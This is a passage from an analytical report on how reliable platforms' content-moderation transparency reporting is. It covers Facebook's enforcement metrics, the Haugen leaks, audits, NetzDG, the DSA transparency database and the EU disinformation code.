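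Neither method guarantees that serious conduct will become public. In 2026, in response to legal action, the Norwegian operator Telenor admitted that it had given Myanmar's military government call logs and location data about suspected opponents after the 2021 coup. Activists say this led to arrests and executions. GNI had passed Telenor in the 2021/22 cycle, which appears to have covered the first months after the coup. The board may have known about the handovers and accepted that the company had acted under duress, which the good-faith standard would allow. RDR counted Telenor among only five operators that had committed to resisting inappropriate demands.

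## Facebook's reports on the content it removes

GNI's assessors look at how companies respond to governments, whereas Facebook's Community Standards Enforcement Report, published since May 2018, gives figures on how the company enforces its own rules for what users may post. Outside academics in 2019 and the accounting firm EY in 2022 both assessed the figures favourably. Between those assessments, leaked documents revealed that employees thought the company was deleting less than 5% of hate speech, while its best-known public figure on hate speech was 97%. Both figures could be true because they measure different things.

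### What the report measures

The first edition covered six kinds of content that broke the rules. By the end of 2021 the report covered 14 policy areas on Facebook and 12 on Instagram, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022). (Facebook's parent company had renamed itself Meta that October.) Three of its metrics matter most:

- **Prevalence** = estimated views of violating content ÷ estimated views of all content
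- **Content actioned** = the number of items the company removed, covered with a warning or otherwise acted on
- **Proactive rate** = items the company found before a user reported them ÷ all items actioned

Meta estimates prevalence from a sample of views. A prevalence of 0.05% means that about 5 in every 10,000 views were of violating content. At least two reviewers label each sampled item, and a third breaks any tie. Facebook (2019) explained that it counts views because content does harm when people see it, and a few posts go viral while others reach nobody.

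The number of items Meta reports acting on depends on how it counts them. If it removes a Facebook post with one photo, it counts one item. If it removes a post with four photos, it counts five, one for the post and one for each photo. The total could therefore rise if users started posting more photos at a time.

These were some of the figures for Facebook in the last quarter of 2021:

| Policy area | Prevalence | Content actioned | Proactive rate | Items later restored |
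|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.02–0.03% | 17.4 million | 95.9% | 293,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 0.11–0.12% | 8.2 million | 58.8% | 363,900 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.03% | 27.3 million | 97.7% | 298,700 |
| Violent and graphic content | 0.03–0.04% | 25.2 million | 99.5% | 6,100 |

### A high proactive rate with few removals

Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts on a platform. The company removes 400 of them, 380 that its software found first and 20 that users reported. Its proactive rate is 380 ÷ 400, or 95%, but it has removed only 4% of the hateful posts. The proactive rate leaves out the other 9,600, so it would still be 95% if there were a million of them.

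Now suppose the company hides its reporting button behind several menus. Users give up, and the company removes only 5 posts because of their reports.

| | Easy reporting | Hard reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Removed after the company found them first | 380 | 380 |
| Removed after a user's report | 20 | 5 |
| Total removed | 400 | 385 |
| Share of hateful posts removed | 4% | 3.85% |
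| Proactive rate | 95% | 98.7% |

The company now removes fewer hateful posts, and its proactive rate has gone up.

Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* reprints the opening of a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* investigation. The *Journal* found that two years earlier, Facebook had cut the time its reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. It concluded that these steps made Facebook's AI look more successful in the company's public statistics than it was.

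The motive was probably to save money. Newslaundry's *Facebook review team faced cost cuts amid rise in divisive content* (2021) reports that an internal note of August 6, 2019 proposed cutting costs by reviewing fewer user reports, fewer posts that software had flagged and fewer appeals. The Daily Dot found that the options included ignoring complaints that seemed "benign" and "adding friction to the appeals process." None of this suggests that employees set out to raise the proactive rate, but if the *Journal* is right, the effect was the same as if they had.

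### The documents Frances Haugen disclosed

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal material before leaving the company in May 2021. Her lawyers then filed at least eight complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, accusing Facebook of misleading investors. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes two internal estimates from the complaint about hate speech. In one, an employee wrote that Facebook acted against about 2% of hate speech and would struggle to exceed 10–20% without a major change in strategy. The other estimate was that Facebook deleted less than 5% of hate speech, and even that was described as optimistic.

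Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes more of the second document, which put the share at around 0.6% for violence and incitement. Another study gave a figure of 0.23% for hate speech in Afghanistan. Kissane also notes that the complaints naturally include documents that contradict Facebook's public statements, and that much of the context is missing, probably including internal disagreement.

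It isn't entirely clear what these estimates measured. The complaint's excerpts refer to a share of all hate speech, but the *Journal* described what appear to be the same estimates as the share of *views* of hate speech that came from posts Facebook's automated systems removed. The two shares could differ a good deal, because a hateful post that software deletes within seconds counts as a removed post but adds almost nothing to the share of views. If the *Journal*'s description is right, Facebook may have been removing more than 5% of hateful posts. Even so, the estimates are far below what most readers would have taken a rate above 90% to mean.

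Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sometimes blurred the difference. He told senators in April 2018 that AI flagged 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content "that we take down" before any person saw it. A day later, he told a House committee that the figure was 99% of such content "in our system", a far bigger claim. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zuckerberg also told Congress in 2020 that the company removed 94% of the hate speech it found. Journalists made similar mistakes. Kissane quotes Ars Technica, which wrote that algorithms caught about 95% of hate speech on Facebook before anyone could report it.

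In *Cross-checking Facebook* (2021), written for RDR, Rochefort and Rogoff accept that the public and internal figures were "not technically contradictory," but call the pairing typical of a long-standing strategy of obscuring and omitting information. They themselves describe the 95% as the share of identified hate speech posts that Facebook removes, which is not what the proactive rate measures either. If specialists in company disclosures can misread the figure, ordinary users were unlikely to read it correctly.

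The documents also show that Facebook shielded some politicians and celebrities from normal enforcement of its rules, under a program called XCheck. An internal report from the complaints acknowledged that these users could break the rules "without any consequences" and that staff were reviewing less than 10% of the content the program covered. Facebook replied that the program was meant to add a second check in difficult cases. Readers could not have detected the program from the three main metrics, because all of them combine famous and ordinary users.

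### Facebook's case for prevalence

Facebook answered the leaks within weeks. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, its vice president of integrity, Rosen (2021), denied that the company had misrepresented its progress. Rosen conceded that the proactive rate, then above 97%, does not show what Facebook misses. Rosen pointed out that Facebook had consistently called prevalence, which does show this, the most important metric. The prevalence of hate speech was about 0.05% of views, half its level three quarters earlier.

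Rosen also argued that removals are the wrong thing to count. Facebook deletes a post automatically only when it is very confident that the post breaks the rules, because it would otherwise delete posts by people describing or condemning the abuse they had received. When it is less sure, it can show the post to fewer people. A company that did this well could have both a low removal rate and low prevalence.

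Prevalence is clearly the better metric, because a company cannot lower it by ignoring complaints. Axios' *Facebook says very few people actually see hate speech on its platform* (2020) reported a prevalence of 10–11 views per 10,000 in late 2020, consistent with the fall Rosen described.

But prevalence has weaknesses too. The denominator includes views of all content on the platform, so even a serious problem looks small. At 0.05%, every billion views include half a million views of hate speech. A single worldwide average can also hide a country where enforcement barely works. According to one of Haugen's complaints, Facebook lacked software to detect hate speech in Hindi and Bengali, so it never flagged much of the anti-Muslim content in those languages.

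Facebook also decides what counts as a violation. If it narrows its rules on hate speech, some posts stop counting towards prevalence even though people see them as often as before.

### What the academics and EY checked

Facebook set up the first outside review itself. It asked seven academics, including specialists in criminology, law and political science, whether its published metrics were accurate and meaningful. Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019) explains that Facebook paid them a fixed fee before they wrote the report, so the payment did not depend on their conclusions.

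In Facebook's own summary, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, Plumb (2019) reports that the academics found the metrics reasonable and compared them to official crime statistics. They also judged Facebook's method for auditing reviewers' decisions to be well designed, if Facebook carried it out as described, but they could not tell whether it did. Plumb's longer response, *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019), states that the group had no access to user data and did not audit the data behind the metrics. The group relied on confidential briefings, more detailed breakdowns of the figures and conversations with Facebook's engineers and data scientists.

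Six months later, Facebook (2019) announced that it had found a discrepancy in its accounting. It was correcting its published figures on content actioned, the proactive rate, appeals and restored content for the third quarter of 2018 to the first quarter of 2019. The error showed the limits of such a review, because a group that had not examined the underlying data had little chance of catching it.

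The academics did identify the gap that the leaks later exposed. One of their 15 recommendations was that Facebook report the content it acted on as a proportion of all the violating content it estimated to exist (the 4% in the worked example). To calculate this, Facebook would first have to estimate the number of violating posts, and the academics agreed that its existing samples were poorly suited to that. Facebook samples views, so it rarely picks up posts that few people see and can miss posts that its software deletes at once. Plumb wrote that a reliable estimate would take an entirely new labelling effort, which was not a priority.

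The technical objection was reasonable, but Facebook's employees were producing similar rough estimates that year. Facebook could have published one with a wide margin of error and an explanation. Readers would then have known whether the company was removing most hate speech or only a small part of it.

EY assessed Meta's internal controls as of the end of 2021 and the metrics for that year's last quarter, under the American accounting profession's standards. On May 6, 2022, it gave the opinion that the controls were suitably designed and that Meta had calculated the metrics according to its stated criteria, in all material respects. The opinion is valuable evidence that the metrics were accurate in this narrow sense. Very few voluntary reports by technology companies have had any comparable check, and Rosen said no other company had volunteered for one.

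EY said it gave no opinion on Meta's rules or on how Meta identified, labelled and acted on content. This exclusion matters most for prevalence, because that metric depends on reviewers labelling the sampled posts correctly. EY also warned that different but acceptable ways of measuring could produce materially different results. In the worked example, EY's assurance would cover the division of 380 by 400, but not whether the 400 posts were hateful. EY would also have no reason to mention the 9,600 that stayed up.

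Internal estimates like those in Haugen's documents may be rarer now. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that after Haugen's disclosures, company lawyers edited the results of almost every research report Sattizahn published there. Lawyers also blocked some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data. If this was common practice, a future leak might contain less because employees had not been allowed to do the research.

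### What outsiders can check for themselves

RDR complained in 2021 that Facebook did not publish the data researchers would need to verify its enforcement. Facebook had also obstructed some attempts to collect such data independently. Decode's critical timeline, *Secrecy at all costs*, cites a January 2019 ProPublica report that Facebook had blocked at least three outside tools for studying how advertisers targeted its users.

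Meta also publishes a separate report on the most widely viewed content on Facebook. Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Fourth Quarter 2022* (2023) acknowledged that the edition for the end of 2022 included a post designed to bait users into engaging with it, and another from a page that Meta later took down for repeatedly breaking its rules. Such lists let readers look at real examples instead of just percentages. But they cover a tiny part of what people see. The 20 most viewed web domains together accounted for about 0.3% of views in Facebook's feed in late 2025.

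Outside groups can also collect hateful posts and check whether Facebook removes them. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* found that Facebook's systems deleted half of the hate speech it classed as actionable. That is far above the leaked estimates but doesn't disprove them, because the study covers only one country and an outside group can test only the posts it finds.

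### Comparing one year with another

Meta keeps a public log of corrections and changes in method, *Corrections and adjustments*. When it changed how it calculated the proactive rate at the end of 2022, several rates moved even though its approach to detection had not changed. The log gives the figures for two quarters under both methods, which is good practice. Meta also explains there that between early 2020 and early 2022 it left some users' objections out of its count of appeals because it didn't have enough reviewers to consider them.

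Prevalence can shift for similar reasons. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to better training for reviewers and changes to their work, which altered how they labelled the samples. Without this explanation, a reader would reasonably conclude that users were seeing more nudity.

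In the same document, Meta announced that it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the fall to large language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. That may be right, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from better enforcement and how much, if any, came from the new way of measuring.

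### Meta's figures since January 2025

In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on speech and dropped its American fact-checkers. It also limited its active searches mainly to the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and began to rely more on users' reports. The first report after the change showed that Facebook had acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. That was about 80% fewer than in the last quarter of 2021.

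The fall was the expected result of the new policy, and the report disclosed it. But readers cannot tell from the number alone how much of the fall came from the narrower rules, how much from weaker detection and how much from any change in what people posted.

Meta now puts more emphasis on avoiding wrongful removals. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta announced that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. A company can achieve such a cut just by removing less content. If it took down 80% fewer posts and chose them no more carefully, it would make 80% fewer mistakes.

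A better measure is precision, the share of the content Meta acted on that really broke the rules. Meta began to publish it in late 2025, six years after the academics had asked for accuracy rates. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta has also described its mistakes as less than 0.1% of all the content that users produced in a quarter. Both figures may be correct, but the second is much more flattering because its denominator is hundreds of billions of posts, nearly all of which Meta had no reason to touch. Neither figure covers violating posts that Meta left up.

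Meta reported that prevalence was stable in most policy areas in the first half of 2026. The main exception was violent and graphic content, which rose to 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook, an increase Meta blamed on real-world events. The figure was about six times as high as in late 2021, though changes in rules and labelling make the comparison uncertain.

Critics describe a sharper deterioration. In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (Hutchinson, *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, 2026). eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) describes a steep rise in violent threats against American politicians. Meta has rejected a similar claim about antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy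 changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

These findings can be compatible with stable prevalence. A surge of abuse under politicians' posts would barely change an average across everything people see on Facebook, and comments that the new rules permit would not count as violations. To determine whether hate speech increased, researchers would need to apply one fixed definition of it to random samples of content from before and after the change. Meta has the data to do this, but its published metrics don't provide that comparison.

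Since 2026 Meta has published its enforcement figures twice a year instead of quarterly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) explained that this would align them with the reports that EU law requires. *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta also made it easier for users in the EU to flag illegal content in November 2026. If those users start reporting more posts before Meta finds them, its proactive rate could fall even as it removes more.

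## Mandatory reporting in Germany and under the EU's Digital Services Act

Meta decides what its worldwide enforcement report measures. Germany limited some of that freedom in 2018 with a law requiring social networks to report on complaints about illegal content, and the EU introduced much broader requirements in 2023. These laws have produced far more information than companies volunteered, and auditors have found errors in it. But the figures are still hard to compare, and companies' reports often contradict the data they submit to the EU's public database.

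### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, usually called NetzDG, took full effect in January 2018. It required social networks to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months (Gollatz, Riedl and Pohlmann, *Germany*, 2018). Companies faced fines of up to €50 million.

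The first reports covered January to June 2018. Most of the figures below come from HIIG, a Berlin research institute. YouTube's total comes from The Local's *Facebook and Youtube publish figures on usage of ‘hate speech law’* (2018).

| Network | Items reported | Items removed or blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 11% |

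The three reports' figures may not even be in the same unit. Facebook's 1,704 items came from 886 complaints, according to Diario El Vistazo, and accounts of the other two reports use "complaints" and "items" for the same number.

Facebook took complaints under its own rules through one channel and complaints under NetzDG through a separate form. The justice ministry blamed Facebook's low count on the form, which was complicated to fill in, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law*. Google and Twitter had made NetzDG complaints easier to file. Many people who saw an illegal post on Facebook probably used the ordinary channel, and Facebook left those complaints out of its report, so its low count is not evidence that it carried less illegal content.

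Facebook also had a reason to prefer its ordinary reporting channel. The Counter Extremism Project (2019), a campaign group, argued that companies reduced their risk of liability under NetzDG by removing posts under their own rules. But according to Clifford Chance's *Facebook issued with 2 million euro fine* (2019), the law required a complaints procedure that users could easily recognise and reach directly.

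In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million over the report, mainly because it gave incomplete information on the number of complaints, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019). Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook hit with fine for under-reporting illegal content complaints in Germany* (2019) explains that Facebook had counted only complaints made through the NetzDG channel. The office also found gaps in what Facebook had published about its reviewers' language skills and training. Facebook's omission closely resembles the hypothetical company's omission of emailed complaints, but in Germany a regulator could punish it.

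Facebook called the law unclear, and CMS Law-Now's *Facebook fined EUR 2 m for infringement of Germany's Network Enforcement Act* (2019) reported that the company would file an objection. The fine was still not final at the end of May 2020, according to a statement from the Federal Office on the website of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. By then the office had opened about 1,440 proceedings under NetzDG, and only this one had led to a fine.

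Facebook's second report, published before the fine, listed about 500 complaints, while YouTube's listed 250,957, according to the legal newsletter IRIS. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019) judged the first reports unsuitable as a basis for developing the law. The government had wanted evidence on how companies handled illegal speech, but the totals depended too heavily on how each company let people complain. A later bill to amend the law was meant to make the reports more informative and easier to compare.

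### What the Digital Services Act requires

NetzDG stopped applying to YouTube on August 25, 2023, because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) took precedence. The DSA's strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission enforces these rules and decides which services they cover. It added ChatGPT to the covered services in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

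These services must publish reports on content moderation twice a year. They must also send an entry to a public database, without undue delay, whenever they restrict a user's content or account. Each entry includes the grounds for the decision and whether software was involved, but not the content itself. Outsiders can therefore count decisions and look for patterns, but cannot check whether a particular decision was right.

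The database covers decisions based on a company's own rules as well as those based on the law. In principle, this closes the gap that Facebook's two channels created in Germany.

Companies initially chose the format of their DSA reports. The Commission then introduced common templates, which apply to data from July 2025 onwards. The first reports using these templates were due at the end of February 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* (2026).

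### Where reports and database disagree

A company's report and its database entries should describe the same decisions, so researchers can check one against the other. If they differ, at least one is wrong or the company counted differently in each. The comparison cannot show which figure is right, and it misses any decision the company left out of both.

In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) made the first systematic comparison of platforms' database entries with their transparency reports. They analysed 353 million entries that eight social media platforms had submitted in the database's first 100 days. X, formerly Twitter, had the most serious problems. In its transparency report, it disclosed about 2.05 million moderation actions over 54 days, but it submitted only 466,400 database entries in the 100 days, which partly overlapped with the 54. It also attributed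 74% of its actions against accounts to automated systems in the report, yet marked every database entry as involving no automation.

Other platforms' figures were also contradictory. TikTok reported that 45% of its removals of non-advertising content were automated, but the figure in the database was 95%. Facebook reported that 94% of its removals were automated, but it marked no database entries as fully automated. Facebook's discrepancy may come from how Meta defines "fully automated", because the company uses human reviewers to check how well its software performs.

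At least one error seems to have been an honest mistake. Snapchat attributed several hundred entries to "trusted flaggers", a legal status that no organisation held at the time, apparently because it already had its own program with the same name.

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from 131 million entries submitted to the database in November 2023. It found that the database gave some new insight into moderation, but that its structure left platforms much discretion over how they described their decisions.

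*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) examined only Instagram. Instagram's third DSA report listed 18.0 million terminated accounts, 5.4 million more than the DSA Transparency Database. Its fourth listed 18.5 million, 5.3 million fewer than the database. Because the difference changed direction, a failure to submit entries to the database cannot alone explain both results.

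Instagram's reports also had internal problems. In the first, 71.4 million of the 76.3 million removals, or 94%, fit none of the listed categories. By the fourth report, nearly all removals fit a category, but the total had fallen to 6.8 million and Instagram did not explain why.

### The first reports on common templates

The templates were supposed to fix many of these problems. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) tested them by comparing eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with all 630 million entries the platforms had submitted for those months. The table shows, in millions, the actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own rules.

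| Platform | Company's report | Database |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 | 169.2 |
| Pinterest | 184.3 | 168.6 |
| Facebook | 171.8 | 183.9 |
| Instagram | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 30.0 | 0.2 |
| X | 20.9 | 0 |
| Snapchat | 19.8 | 0.7 |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 | 0.2 |

Meta's and Pinterest's reported numbers match those in the database fairly well. For the platforms in the bottom half of the table, the reported number is at least twenty times the database number.

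Different labels may explain some of this. Snapchat attributed almost 1.8 million database entries to notices of illegal content, but listed fewer than 3,000 such actions in its report. It may have put the same decisions in different categories. But Snapchat submitted only 2.45 million entries in total, so relabelling cannot account for the 19.8 million actions in its report. The same is true of X, which submitted about 220,000 entries. These platforms either left most of their decisions out of the database or counted them very differently in their reports.

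Some entries also arrived late. The median delay was 31 days at X and 18 days at TikTok, while LinkedIn usually submitted its entries the same day. X submitted nothing on 52 days.

Even a correctly completed template can contain an implausible number. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Google complained that the Commission had not given precise guidance on how to count users.

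The templates now require platforms to publish one potentially valuable figure, the *recall* of their moderation software, which is normally the share of violating content that the software catches. This is close to what the academics asked Facebook to publish in 2019. Facebook reported 52% and Instagram 73%. YouTube reported 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for ads, a difference so large that the two figures probably measure different things.

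Facebook also reported an *accuracy* of 100%. The two figures are compatible because nearly all posts are harmless. If 5 posts in 10,000 break the rules, software that catches none of them still classifies 99.95% of posts correctly. A reader who saw only the accuracy figure would learn almost nothing about what Facebook misses.

### What the auditors found

The DSA also requires a yearly audit by an outside firm. The company chooses and pays the auditor, as in the GNI's assessments. The law adds some safeguards: the fee cannot depend on the result, the auditor cannot have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, and it cannot work for the same company for more than ten years in a row.

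*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) analysed the first 19 audits, which companies published in late 2024. EY carried out nine of them. Twelve of the 19 services fully met the basic duty to report on content moderation, three met it partly and three failed. LinkedIn's auditor could not reach a conclusion.

Some audits found specific errors in the companies' reports. Zalando's auditor applied the retailer's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers from those Zalando had published. Booking.com had misreported how many government orders it received about illegal or unsafe products. Facebook and Instagram had not reported restrictions on users' ability to earn money from their content. Readers of voluntary reports rarely see findings like these, because the GNI keeps its assessors' reports confidential.

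But few auditors systematically compared the reports with the database. In August 2024, X's auditor, FTI Consulting, passed the company on its duty to submit database entries, eight months after *The DSA Transparency Database* described the mismatches. This is perhaps the clearest case of an auditor approving data that outsiders already had good reason to doubt.

In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no opinion on 14 duties, including the duty to submit database entries, because the Commission was investigating them. Holznagel (2025) argues in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the law does not allow such gaps, and that an audit would be most useful for these duties. FTI, by contrast, examined and criticised X's risk management while an investigation was under way.

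Holznagel also found that EY and Meta had agreed that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. Where the law was vague, EY relied on Meta's definitions. For example, Meta defined dealing with certain complaints "without undue delay" as doing so within 72 hours. A company can pass an audit more easily if it has helped to set the standard. The audits did at least make these definitions public.

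The technical checks have a similar weakness. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They propose that auditors create simulated users and record what the platforms show those users. Auditors who rely on a platform's own explanations can be misled. Earlier research found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

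A Commission official took a more favourable view, telling MLex that auditors had done the first round diligently and that it was largely a success. The official added that many companies were already correcting problems. Both views can be right, because the auditors found missing disclosures and some wrong numbers but did much less to test whether the platforms' systems worked.

The second round, published in late 2025, had better results. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services and finds that the share of positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79%, while negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. Compliance with the reporting duties improved significantly, although problems with the quality of reports persisted. KPMG audits some of these companies, so it has a stake in the findings.

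The overall verdicts are much less useful. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative one. X received one because of the Commission's investigations, although its auditor had not given a negative opinion on any individual duty. Facebook and Instagram were also under investigation, but their auditor responded by giving no overall verdict. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in the first round and the highest share in the second. This may be partly because its auditor graded whole articles of the law, and KPMG then applied each grade to every duty within the article.

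### Penalties under the Act

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It issued its first fine, €120 million, against X in December 2025. The fine was for poor transparency about advertising and a verification badge that misled users, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. TikTok avoided a fine over advertising by making binding commitments, including a better public archive of ads.

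Larger penalties followed in 2026. In July the Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million, its largest DSA fine until then, for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). It had already fined Temu, another marketplace (Chávarri, 2026, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*).

In the first round of audits, auditors found that AliExpress had met every reporting duty that applied to it, but an investor would have been wrong to take those results as a sign of good conduct.

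### Which faults compulsion cured

Companies' disclosures have become more comparable mainly in format. Researchers can now compare hundreds of millions of entries with reports that use the same headings, but companies still interpret those headings differently. The Commission could fix some of these inconsistencies by rejecting files that break its instructions. It would also have to define terms such as "automated" more precisely, as Trujillo and colleagues recommend.

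The case that mandatory reporting improves accuracy is stronger, though it rests more on finding errors than on preventing them. Nobody outside Zalando could have recalculated its figures without access to its internal data. The improvement between the two audit rounds suggests that companies correct some faults once an auditor identifies them. But the mismatches in late 2025 are too large for a reader to trust either source without checking.

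There is less evidence on whether companies game the reporting rules. NetzDG gave companies an incentive to make complaining difficult, since fewer complaints meant fewer cases to handle. The DSA removes some of that incentive by also covering decisions made under companies' own rules. Nobody has shown that the remaining mismatches are deliberate, and many could come from confusion between teams or definitions.

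The DSA's greatest advantage over voluntary schemes is that the Commission can investigate companies and punish them. So far, however, the fines have enforced legal duties rather than voluntary commitments. Audits have begun to cover voluntary codes too. According to Compact, the 2025 round included some companies' commitments under the EU's code on hate speech, and the code on disinformation was due to follow in the next round.

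Compulsory reports seem to have changed little in one recent case. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly risk reports. Meta can still contest the finding.

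## The EU and Australian codes on disinformation

Most disinformation is legal, so rules on illegal content do not cover it. Since 2018, the EU has therefore asked companies to sign a voluntary code, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok now report under it every six months. Researchers have found large gaps in these reports. In January 2025, as the code was about to gain legal force, the companies dropped almost a third of the measures they had accepted. Australia left its code to an industry association, which expelled X in 2023.

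### From the 2018 text to 128 measures

The European Commission initiated the first EU code, and companies signed it in October 2018. The Commission published their first reports in January 2019, according to EUbusiness' *Code of Practice against disinformation* (2019). The Commission and several outside groups then monitored the code. According to Mündges and Park, they similarly concluded that some commitments were vague, the code had no measurable objectives, and nobody independently verified the companies' claims.

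The 2022 version is much more specific. It contains 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures, and most measures specify what a company must explain or count. In commitment 27, for example, companies promise to give approved researchers access to data through an independent body. Its four measures commit companies to helping develop the body, helping fund it, sharing data through it and running pilot programmes in the meantime. A company must disclose its funding for the body and the number of research projects that obtained data.

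Signatories choose which measures to accept. European media regulators consulted them when designing a reporting template, which has 152 separate indicators, according to Park and Mündges's *CoP Monitor*. Companies thus had to answer the same questions under the same headings more than two years before the DSA had common templates. They published the first reports in early 2023 on a shared website, the Transparency Centre, according to EU Reporter's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*.

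### Grading the first reports

Mündges and Park analysed the first reports from Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter, which ran to 859 pages. For each measure, coders recorded whether the company's explanation was incomplete and whether its data were missing or unreliable. They then scored the answer 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good). Two coders worked independently, and the lead authors settled disagreements.

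| Company | Measures with incomplete explanations | Measures with missing or unsuitable data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| All five | 55% | 64% | 1.9 |

An explanation counted as incomplete if it left out even one relevant aspect, so the 55% includes some fairly informative answers. Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist who contributed to the study, wrote in a foreword to the longer report that the four companies other than Twitter had reported in good faith. He thought readers could see the result as either encouraging or disappointing.

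Many of the companies' answers did not give the information the code required. When the code required companies to describe their tools for teaching critical thinking, Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time. Google cited Google Trends, which shows what people search for, as its public source of real-time data on YouTube. It also combined its payments to fact-checkers worldwide with its support for those in the EU, so readers could not work out the European share.

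The companies did worst on support for researchers, with an average score of 1.6. Adequate data was missing for 94% of the measures on manipulation, such as fake accounts. The companies did best on political advertising, with an average of 2.2, but Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter had opted out of most of those measures because they banned political ads. Mündges and Park did not test whether the bans worked.

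Twitter left many sections of its report empty and seemed to have copied others from its website. It also suggested that reporting should take account of each platform's resources. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) called this "a bit rich" from a company whose owner, Elon Musk, had laid off more than 75% of its staff. Twitter left the EU code in May 2023. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, warned it, "You can run, but you can't hide". The DSA still applied to Twitter, and later that year the Commission opened proceedings against it, partly over its efforts to combat manipulation.

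### TikTok's and Meta's figures on fake accounts

TikTok reported that fake accounts made up 0.0067% of its monthly active users. Meta estimated the share on its platforms at around 5%, almost 750 times as high. Mündges and Park considered TikTok's figure implausibly low.

TikTok later changed its method. In its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025, the figure is 2.46%. TikTok removed 26.3 million fake accounts in the EU over those six months, or about 4.4 million a month, which is 2.46% of its 178 million EU users.

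The new figure is more plausible, but it still isn't comparable with Meta's. TikTok's ratio depends on how many fake accounts it catches, whereas Meta estimates how many exist on its platforms. If TikTok's detection got worse, its ratio would fall, and a careless reader would think the problem had shrunk.

TikTok now breaks its figures down by country, which many of the first reports failed to do, but the breakdown is hard to interpret. TikTok removed 2.2 million fake accounts in Finland and 277,000 in Belgium, which has about twice as many people. TikTok assigns each account to the country where it was last active, which may not be the country whose users it was meant to deceive.

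Microsoft's first report used a flawed measure of fake followers on LinkedIn. It counted the fake accounts that followed at least one profile or page, so an account that followed a thousand pages counted once.

### Missing evidence of the code's effects

Mündges and Park did not comprehensively check whether the companies' answers were true, but they noticed some doubtful claims. Earlier research had found that TikTok enforced its ban on political ads poorly and that platforms struggled to stop the sale of fake engagement. Meta wrote "we know this program is working" about its fact-checking labels but offered little evidence.

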